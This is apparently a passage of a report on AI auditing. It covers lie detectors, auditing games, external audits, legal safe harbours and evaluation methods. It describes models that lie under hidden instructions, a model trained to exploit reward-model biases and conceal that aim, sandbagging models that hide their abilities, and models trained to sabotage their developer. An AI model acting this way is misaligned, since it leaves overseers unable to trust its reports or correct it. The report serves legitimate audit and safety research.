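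For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used *Liars' Bench*, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from existing language models. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model follows an instruction to deceive and misjudges a statement it otherwise judges correctly. In one lie, Llama described Bishkek as a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The detector is given the question and the reply but not the instructions.

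The table shows average AUROC scores for the largest detectors. A transcript is one question with the model's reply.

| What the auditor sees | Transcripts | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 100 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Text only | 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 3,000 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
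| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Text, word probabilities and six hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Most of the benefit of access came from a single hidden layer close to the output. On average, this layer added 0.13, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor of these models would gain little by arguing with the company for access to the remaining layers.

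The amount of extra data needed to make up for less access varied by model. For Mistral, a detector with 1,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scored about the same as one with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer (0.86 against 0.85). For Qwen, a detector without hidden layers scored far lower even with 3,000 transcripts than one with a hidden layer and 100 transcripts. An access requirement based on tests of Mistral could therefore be wrong for Qwen.

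Making the detector 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the neural networks, which suggests the signal in the hidden layers is easy to read.

### Unfamiliar kinds of lies

Real auditors don't know in advance what kinds of lies a new model tells. The researchers therefore tried their detectors on three kinds that were not in the training data:

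- A user states a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing an answer that it knows.
- A user with a harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question, and the model gives a different letter from its normal answer.
- The model claims the opposite of its usual description of itself, for example that it is selfish when it normally says it is supportive.

With full access and the most data, the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. Multiple-choice lies were the hardest to detect. When Llama told them, detectors with full access scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while detectors with only text and word probabilities scored 0.57. The pattern was similar for Mistral. Full access still helped in other cases, such as when Qwen denied knowing an answer, where it raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87.

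For detectors with access to hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028, although scores improved for some combinations of model and lie. Larger detectors raised the average score by about 0.03.

A plausible explanation is that the detectors learned to recognise traces of an instruction to deceive in the model's internal activity, since almost every lie in the training data followed such an instruction. More access and more examples can help a detector learn those traces more precisely, but the traces don't help it detect lies the model tells without being instructed to. Consistent with this, Llama's scores fell least on false self-descriptions, where the hidden instructions can also tell the model to lie. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore do better to collect several kinds of lies than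 thousands of examples of one kind.

### Limits of the experiments

All three audits were simulations in which the researchers knew the right answers and had every level of access, two advantages a real auditor lacks. Two of the audits used tiny classifiers trained on artificial data, and the third tested large language models only on benchmark questions.

The results are also lower bounds, because another method might do better with the same resources. A poor score without hidden layers doesn't prove that the auditor needs them, since someone may invent a better test that uses only outputs. The level curves, however, overstate performance in one respect. They show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor can't know which of her detectors is the best.

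"Computing power" here means only the size of the detector. Auditors of frontier models may need far more computation to retrain a model or to run it on tasks that last for hours, and the experiments don't measure the value of either. They also don't cover auditors who choose each query based on the last answer, as a human tester would.

Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit question, rather than access alone. This is sensible, although exactly how much of one makes up for less of another depends too much on these set-ups to put into a regulation. A company that refuses to reveal its model's hidden layers could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead. More queries would be much less useful to an auditor who suspects that the company is faking the answers.

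### Auditing games with human teams

Auditing games test people as well as detectors. One team plants a flaw in a model, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is.

In the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, according to *Diff Mining* (2026). The planted objective was to get high scores by exploiting these supposed biases, and the researchers then trained the model to hide it.

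Three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that the team with only API access failed, whereas a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded. This suggests that access matters, but one failed team is weak evidence because teams also differ in skill and luck. It is also unclear how much of the successful team's advantage came from the weights and how much from the training data.

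Later work on an open copy of the model also supports the case for deeper access. Anthropic found that simple black-box methods failed to uncover the objective, while an internal feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the false beliefs. Anthropic did not run a game with this copy, so it is unclear whether the feature would have led a team to the answer. *Diff Mining* describes a method that examines how retraining changed the model's scores for possible next words. The method easily found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

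Access to the models was not enough for auditors to classify them reliably in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people had to judge whether each of five models was "sandbagging", or hiding its true abilities, as two of them were. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models, and it classified two correctly. Both scores were below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

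Retraining was still the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so auditors can use it to measure a model's full ability but not to prove that the model was sandbagging. The game involved one team of auditors, and their opponents had deliberately built the models to mislead them, so flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find than the result suggests.

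### Auditing games with AI auditors

A human auditor who has learned the answer can't repeat the same auditing game, so many newer games use AI agents as auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

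The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format, where it was less likely to hide its behaviour. Tools that used internal activity helped on some models but never matched the best black-box tools, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

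The agent often used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could request text continuations but had to write the openings itself, it never used the tool. In other cases it misread good evidence or followed false leads from a tool. Brief white-box access may therefore be of little practical benefit to an outside auditor who has no time to learn how to use it.

The training method affected the agent's success rate at least as much as the tools did. Across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group better resembles a frontier model with a real flaw. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers plant the behaviours in games like these through narrow retraining, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds them would also find behaviours that arise naturally.

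Liu and Yang's study of stroke models is more encouraging for black-box auditors. Their AI auditor found nearly every planted flaw through queries alone, and in a small comparison using two neural networks, access to the weights barely improved its description of the models. However, the flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. Hints also helped in *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, where auditors tried to tell a compromised image model from a harmless counterpart. Methods based on adversarial attacks were right every time when auditors had hints about the harmful behaviour.

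The stroke auditor also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small. Goyal and colleagues didn't measure the time someone would need to sort through such a list.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) showed how much this sorting can matter. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Averaging thousands of results hid clear evidence in the transcripts against the other two, including statements that they intended to sabotage Anthropic. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts correctly identified all five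 models within two hours.

The saboteurs had not learned to hide, so this was an easy test. The researcher also does similar work in Anthropic's real pre-release audits and knows what a normal model's transcripts look like. An outsider with the same 2,100 transcripts might need much longer than two hours, or a set of transcripts from earlier models for comparison.

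## Auditing without the company's permission

The auditors in these games worked on models that a developer or research team had given them. Many audits have no such arrangement, and the company may learn of them only when the results appear. Academics, journalists and campaign groups test the product with the same access as customers, or collect its past outputs. They choose their own questions and need nobody's approval to publish, but they get no help from the company's staff and no warning when the system changes.

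### Matched inputs

An auditor can send a chatbot two versions of a request many times, changing only one trait, such as a person's name. The benchmark AgentFairBench does this with synthetic profiles. *What's in a Name?* (Haim, Salinas and Nyarko, 2024) used 42 prompt templates to ask GPT-4 and other language models for advice about named people, for example in negotiations over a car. The advice systematically disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities, and it disadvantaged names associated with Black women the most.

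Auditors who use this method often change more than they intend. A name can suggest age or social class as well as race, so a careful auditor uses many names for each group. The prompts may also contain too little detail. When the researchers added a relevant number, such as a valuation of the car, the number counteracted the bias. If real customers usually supply such numbers, an audit without them will overstate the bias that customers face.

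### Test accounts

A video feed adapts to each user, so a blank account shows little about what people see. Auditors therefore create accounts, give each one a controlled history and record what the service recommends. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments of this kind on TikTok before the 2024 US presidential election, with accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Some accounts first watched Republican videos and others Democratic ones. The Republican accounts then received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than the Democratic accounts did, and differences in the videos' popularity didn't explain the gap.

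Automated accounts don't behave like typical users, although they are often treated as if they do. They don't get bored, follow friends or search for recipes between political videos. The experiments support the conclusion that TikTok's system responded differently to two kinds of account history, but they don't measure what the average voter saw.

### Donated data

Volunteers can also share their own records, typically through a browser extension. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), the Mozilla Foundation recruited 37,380 people, who reported 3,362 videos they wished they hadn't watched. YouTube had recommended 71% of these videos.

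That figure is less damning than it looks, because a YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations drove about 70% of viewing time. Donated data often lacks such a baseline. Mozilla's more useful finding was that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. But people who install a tool for reporting bad recommendations may be quicker than other users to judge a recommendation bad.

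### Public records and outputs

Sometimes the system's decisions are already in public records. ProPublica, a US news organisation, used a public records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It then checked for new charges over the next two years. Among people with no new charge, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants.

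The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, because a given score implied the same risk for both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data if nobody has specified the fairness criterion.

To see how both sides can be right, suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those labelled high-risk and 20% of those labelled low-risk reoffend.

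- In group A, the tool labels 50 people high-risk. Forty people reoffend (30 + 10). Of the 60 who don't, 20 had the high-risk label, or 33%.
- In group B, the tool labels 20 people high-risk. Twenty-eight people reoffend (12 + 16). Of the 72 who don't, eight had the high-risk label, or 11%.

The label means the same thing in both groups, yet people in group A who won't reoffend are three times as likely to receive it. An auditor should therefore state and justify her measure before she looks at the results. She should also remember that court files record charges rather than crimes, so heavier policing of one group can make its members look more dangerous than they are.

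### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known uninvited audit of an AI product needed only photographs and a public interface. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified faces as male or female. None of the companies documented its service's accuracy on existing benchmarks.

Those benchmarks would have hidden the problem anyway, because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. The researchers built their own benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

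The services classified 87.9% to 93.7% of all the faces correctly. They misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments could have caused the gap, so the researchers repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where photograph quality was similar across skin types. In that analysis, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one from the other groups.

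The researchers couldn't establish the cause. They suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data, which they couldn't inspect. They also weren't complete outsiders, since Gebru worked at Microsoft Research.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three services in 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies not named in the first audit. The table shows error rates for darker-skinned women.

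| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. Microsoft said it had changed its training data and testing practices. Amazon and Kairos, which had faced no such publicity, had error rates roughly equal to those of the named companies a year earlier. This is good evidence that the companies could fix the problem quickly, and suggestive evidence that being named publicly made them do it.

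The comparison can't prove that naming was the cause. The named companies weren't chosen at random, and without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, we can't know whether their error rates were falling too. The companies also knew the test by 2018. A system could do well on posed portraits of politicians and still fail on blurred security footage, so the improvement may not extend to every use. Publicity also doesn't always bring agreement. Amazon, for example, publicly disputed the follow-up's methods.

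### A 2025 audit of chatbots

Generative models are harder to audit in this way because their answers are long and someone has to judge them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC brought together 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries. Their journalists put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then rated about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, including serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the others.

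The broadcasters could judge news from 18 countries in the local languages, which few in-house teams could do. They also had an interest in the outcome, because chatbots compete with them for readers and use their reporting. The journalists often told the chatbot to use their own organisation's reporting where possible. Ordinary users rarely do this, and it may have increased the sourcing errors. The percentages describe models from mid-2025, which the companies have since replaced.

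### Bans, lawsuits and silent changes

Broadcasters are unlikely to lose their accounts for asking a chatbot about the news, but researchers take a bigger risk when they try to make one produce hate speech or attack code. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that the terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of this research. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, without warning or refund, after he showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Its terms told users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

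In the United States, a company could sue an outside auditor under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues point to security researchers who have faced such claims. They also note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company described the newspaper's testing of its model as hacking.

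Fear may distort research more than actual bans do. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder tests, or shared findings only with close contacts, because they didn't know what the company would tolerate. This evidence may understate the problem because it comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, and leaves out those whom companies' terms deterred completely.

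Companies can also cut off access to data. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that X withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024.

When a company updates a model without announcing it, an outside auditor who notices a change in its answers has to guess at the explanation. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. The paper's first draft had tested only primes and showed a steeper drop. Critics pointed out that the model had largely switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime", so it may never have had the ability it seemed to lose. An outside auditor can at least save every answer with its date and model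 version, and repeat a fixed set of questions throughout the audit to detect changes.

### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI developers make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. These rules would typically require researchers to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised.

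One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Under the proposal, protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so someone who misused the model would remain liable. That works for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company that sees someone asking for attack code has to decide quickly whether to stop them. The proposal therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their access keys.

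When a company promises not to punish good-faith research, who judges good faith matters as much as the promise itself. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide what counted as good faith, and most existing safe harbours covered only conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. No company can promise immunity from criminal law, which in some places forbids generating certain images even for a test. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for this kind of AI research, partly because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control over accounts rather than from copyright law.

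Some developers instead run programmes that give selected researchers free credits or deeper access, but an auditor who has to apply to one needs the company's permission. The programmes help the people who get in, but Longpre and colleagues say that applicants may never hear back, that knowing employees seems to improve the chances of getting in, and that a company can favour researchers who share its outlook.

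### Coordinated flaw disclosure

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to send it. Software companies have had procedures for this for decades, but an AI flaw may affect several companies at once, since a prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on others. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many of the same colleagues, proposes three changes:

- Researchers would file a standard report that gives the system's version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates, and how severe and common it is.
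- Developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and protect the people who send them.
- A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might affect.

The standard report would help most with intermittent failures, which are rare in ordinary software. A chatbot may give a harmful answer in three attempts out of 100, and an engineer who tries the prompt once will probably conclude that nothing is wrong. The report should therefore include the number of attempts as well as the prompt.

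The proposal would speed up repairs, but it would also give the company time to prepare its public response. Most security researchers already accept this drawback.

### Data access under Article 40

Safe harbours and disclosure programmes depend on the company's goodwill, whereas Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act creates a legal duty. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

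Researchers ask the company directly for data that is already public, such as posts. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and take only what they need to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections.

To get internal data, researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requests the data on their behalf. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that oversees most of the big platforms, says applicants must also belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The requirement to belong to a research organisation excludes most journalists.

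#### The first year

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied for data from TikTok on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on the platform in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their request included posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators, which the company's own staff could consult at any time. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria.

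Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, blame themselves for much of this. For example, they failed to prove that they worked at universities because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, but its opinion turned out not to be binding in the Irish legal procedure. They had also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Two of the team had taken part in an official pilot of the system, so less experienced applicants may struggle even more.

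Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). An official said the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). By mid-September, regulators had still not approved any request for internal data, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Researchers who want to compare platforms must apply separately for each one.

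Enforcement has gone further for public data. The European Commission has opened several proceedings, accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and fined X.

#### ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first chatbot designated under the law, with a reported 159 million monthly users in the EU (The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). The DSA also requires the company to commission audits itself.

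Vetted researchers could then ask, for instance, how often the chatbot's filters flag conversations with minors, and what happens next. Outsiders cannot learn this by sending prompts. But users' conversations are more sensitive than public posts, so it will be harder to meet the privacy conditions on which the TikTok application failed. Article 40 concerns data about a service's risks, and researchers probably could not use it to obtain a model's weights or test an unreleased version.

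### Which in-house evaluations outsiders can match

Uninvited auditors can match, and sometimes beat, an in-house team when they test a released product for errors that anyone can recognise. A fairness audit of this kind depends mainly on good test data, and Buolamwini and Gebru's photographs suited that purpose better than the benchmarks then in use. Outsiders can also run the same tests on competing products and publish the ranking, which an in-house team has little reason to do if its own product ranks last.

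Audits done without the company's permission are less effective at judging safeguards. A single successful attack proves that a chatbot's safeguards can fail, no matter who carries it out. But to show that failures are rare, an auditor needs to make thousands of attempts against an unchanging system, and the company may suspend her account or update the filter before she finishes.

Outside auditors mostly can't reproduce in-house evaluations of unreleased models, dangerous abilities with safeguards off, or harm among real users, although Article 40 may eventually help with the last. The main exception is models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama. Researchers can run these on their own computers, retrain them and study their internal activity without risking the loss of an account. They still can't see the training data unless the developer publishes it, and their results may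 not apply to a product that adds its own filters.

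## Testing the model

Once an auditor has secured access, or decided to do without it, she states the risk, chooses or builds tasks, gets the model to show its full ability, runs and grades the tests, estimates the uncertainty and interprets the result. In-house teams follow the same steps, and a mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous.

### Stating the risk and choosing a method

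"Biological risk" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that someone with no laboratory training could produce a virus with the model's help but not without it. This claim specifies the person, the task and the comparison, which largely determine the test method.

| Method | Question it suits | Main cost | Can an outsider run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How able is the model, compared with others or with a threshold? | Computing | Yes, through an API |
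| Expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to cause failures) | Can a determined person get past the safeguards? | Experts' time | Yes, but the company may suspend her account |
| Study with human participants | Does the model help people do something harmful? | Recruitment, supervision and sometimes a laboratory | Yes, with enough money |
| Long agent task | What can the model do by itself over hours or days? | Building tasks, timing human experts, computing | Mostly specialist organisations |
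| Fairness test | Does the model treat groups differently? | Good test data | Yes |
| Automated auditing agent | Does the model misbehave in unusual situations? | API fees, reading transcripts | Yes, with free software |
| Interpretability tool | Does the model's internal activity contradict its words? | White-box access, specialist skill | Only on open models or with the company's help |

A cheap method can show whether an expensive one is worthwhile. If a model fails every question on a biology benchmark despite good elicitation, a laboratory trial would probably waste money.

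### Tests with people

The most direct test of the virus risk is a trial in which some people have the model and others don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe one in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks, but those with the models tended to get further through the steps.

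*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 57 people working on computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the participants weren't using the models' full capabilities.

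An auditor who ran only the second kind of study might greatly overestimate how much the models help in a laboratory. But the first study doesn't show that they are useless there. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a serious hindrance or a substantial help. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so neither can establish that a model released today is safe.

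Outsiders ran both studies, on a larger scale than usual. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier studies of this kind, including Anthropic's in-house trials, as using extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 people. However, the laboratory trial offered each participant 39 four-hour sessions, or nearly 24,000 hours across all participants, and no evaluator with a week of pre-release access could repeat it.

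Red-teaming is quicker and suits claims about safeguards. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards. When novices have so little difficulty, their results are enough to show that the safeguards are weak. If novices fail, an auditor needs experts, because a skilled attacker might still succeed. Using ten experts for 40 hours each would take 400 hours of skilled labour, far less than the laboratory trial.

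### Benchmarks and fairness tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is easy to reuse, but the tasks may be in a model's training data. Some of Zhang's participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, where companies that collect training data could find them. An auditor can write new questions of similar difficulty and compare the scores. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the model had memorised the old answers, although the new questions may be harder.

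Writing new tasks takes care. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed human experts on only a little over a third of its narrow cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long the rest would take them. Using a language model to write questions is faster but makes them too uniform. When AISI studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, people's questions were far more varied than machine-written ones.

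The format of a question can also change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scoring 90% on a bias benchmark could score 99% on the same questions without the multiple-choice options. Neither score is a definitive measure of the model's fairness. If customers will use the model to write free-text assessments of job applicants, the format without options is closer to real use, and an auditor should choose it before she knows which format gives the better score. Outsiders can run this test as well as the company can, and it costs little more than the queries.

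### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's test score depends on the tools, time and instructions it received as well as its ability. In a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer describes good elicitation as using the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Even then, the developer treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better techniques.

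The computing budget is a common weak point in testing. An agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or acts, and testers usually cap how many it can use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the cap on cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. They measured each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes 80% of the time. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

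Suppose the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above two hours. An auditor with the smaller budget would put the model at a third of that threshold, and the company could release it with ordinary safeguards. An auditor with the larger budget would put the same model at twice the threshold. The first auditor's measurement would be correct, but she would be wrong to conclude that the model is below the threshold. She has shown only that it can't reliably do two-hour tasks with 2.5 million tokens, and an attacker may pay for more.

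A fixed token cap has the greatest effect on the most worrying tasks, because agents run out of budget on the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and can use billions on a week's work. A low cap also makes progress look slower. Among models from the past year, time horizons rose about 60% faster at the higher budget than at the lower one.

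An auditor can check for this problem by plotting the score against the token budget. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, she has found only a lower bound. She may not be able to afford enough tokens to find the upper limit. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points on hard cybersecurity tasks. If a doubling adds five points, 20 more points require 16 times the budget.

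Extra computing doesn't help on every benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by AISI researchers of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from a typical level to a much higher one added about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. It added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, and about as little on a medical one. At the maximum budget, the SWE-Bench Pro runs would use 30 billion tokens for each model (100 tasks, ten attempts per task and 30 million tokens per attempt). An auditor can run a small pilot to find out whether a larger budget is worthwhile.

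The researchers also let models submit many answers to the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the score by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Whether such feedback is fair depends on the risk being tested. A hacker can see whether an attack has worked, but someone who asks a chatbot an obscure factual question usually has nobody to check the answer.

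*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that most papers on what models can do don't describe the elicitation behind their claims. It also cites METR's finding that, on certain agent tasks, better elicitation made much more difference than a newer version of the model. In-house teams have an advantage in elicitation because they know the model's settings and have months to practise. An outside auditor can reduce this advantage by asking for the team's scaffold and prompts, then trying to beat the team's score.

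### Long agent tasks

Agent tests measure what a model can do without a person guiding each step. METR estimates models' 50% time horizons using tasks that people have also attempted. Its original results showed that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

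Models do worse at some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do everything an employee does in that time.

Some agent tests simulate a complete cyberattack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulations, including a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. METR shows that a nonprofit can run agent tests on public models, but few university teams could afford to build and time a set of day-long tasks.

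### Grading

Programs can grade tasks with checkable answers quickly and consistently, but they may accept work that a person would reject. Code can pass every test and still be too badly written to use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. An automatic check may be enough for a cyberattack, since the attacker only needs the code to work.

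Results also depend on the rule for counting a success. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The "any answer" rule works for testing whether a model could help an attacker, who can try every answer, but not for testing medical advice, because a patient will follow the last answer given.

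Auditors increasingly use language models to grade long answers. These graders' errors matter most when the behaviour being tested is rare. Suppose the audited model deceives users in 10 of 1,000 transcripts. A grader that detects 90% of deceptions and wrongly flags 2% of honest transcripts will flag about 29, of which 20 are honest. The apparent rate of deception is 2.9%, nearly three times the real rate of 1%.

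An auditor who has measured the grader's errors can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the apparent rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (0.029 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1%. To measure the errors, people have to grade a sample of both flagged and unflagged transcripts, because checking only the flagged ones won't show what the grader missed. The correction may not hold for a different model, because the grader may be less reliable on that model's transcripts.

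### Estimating the uncertainty

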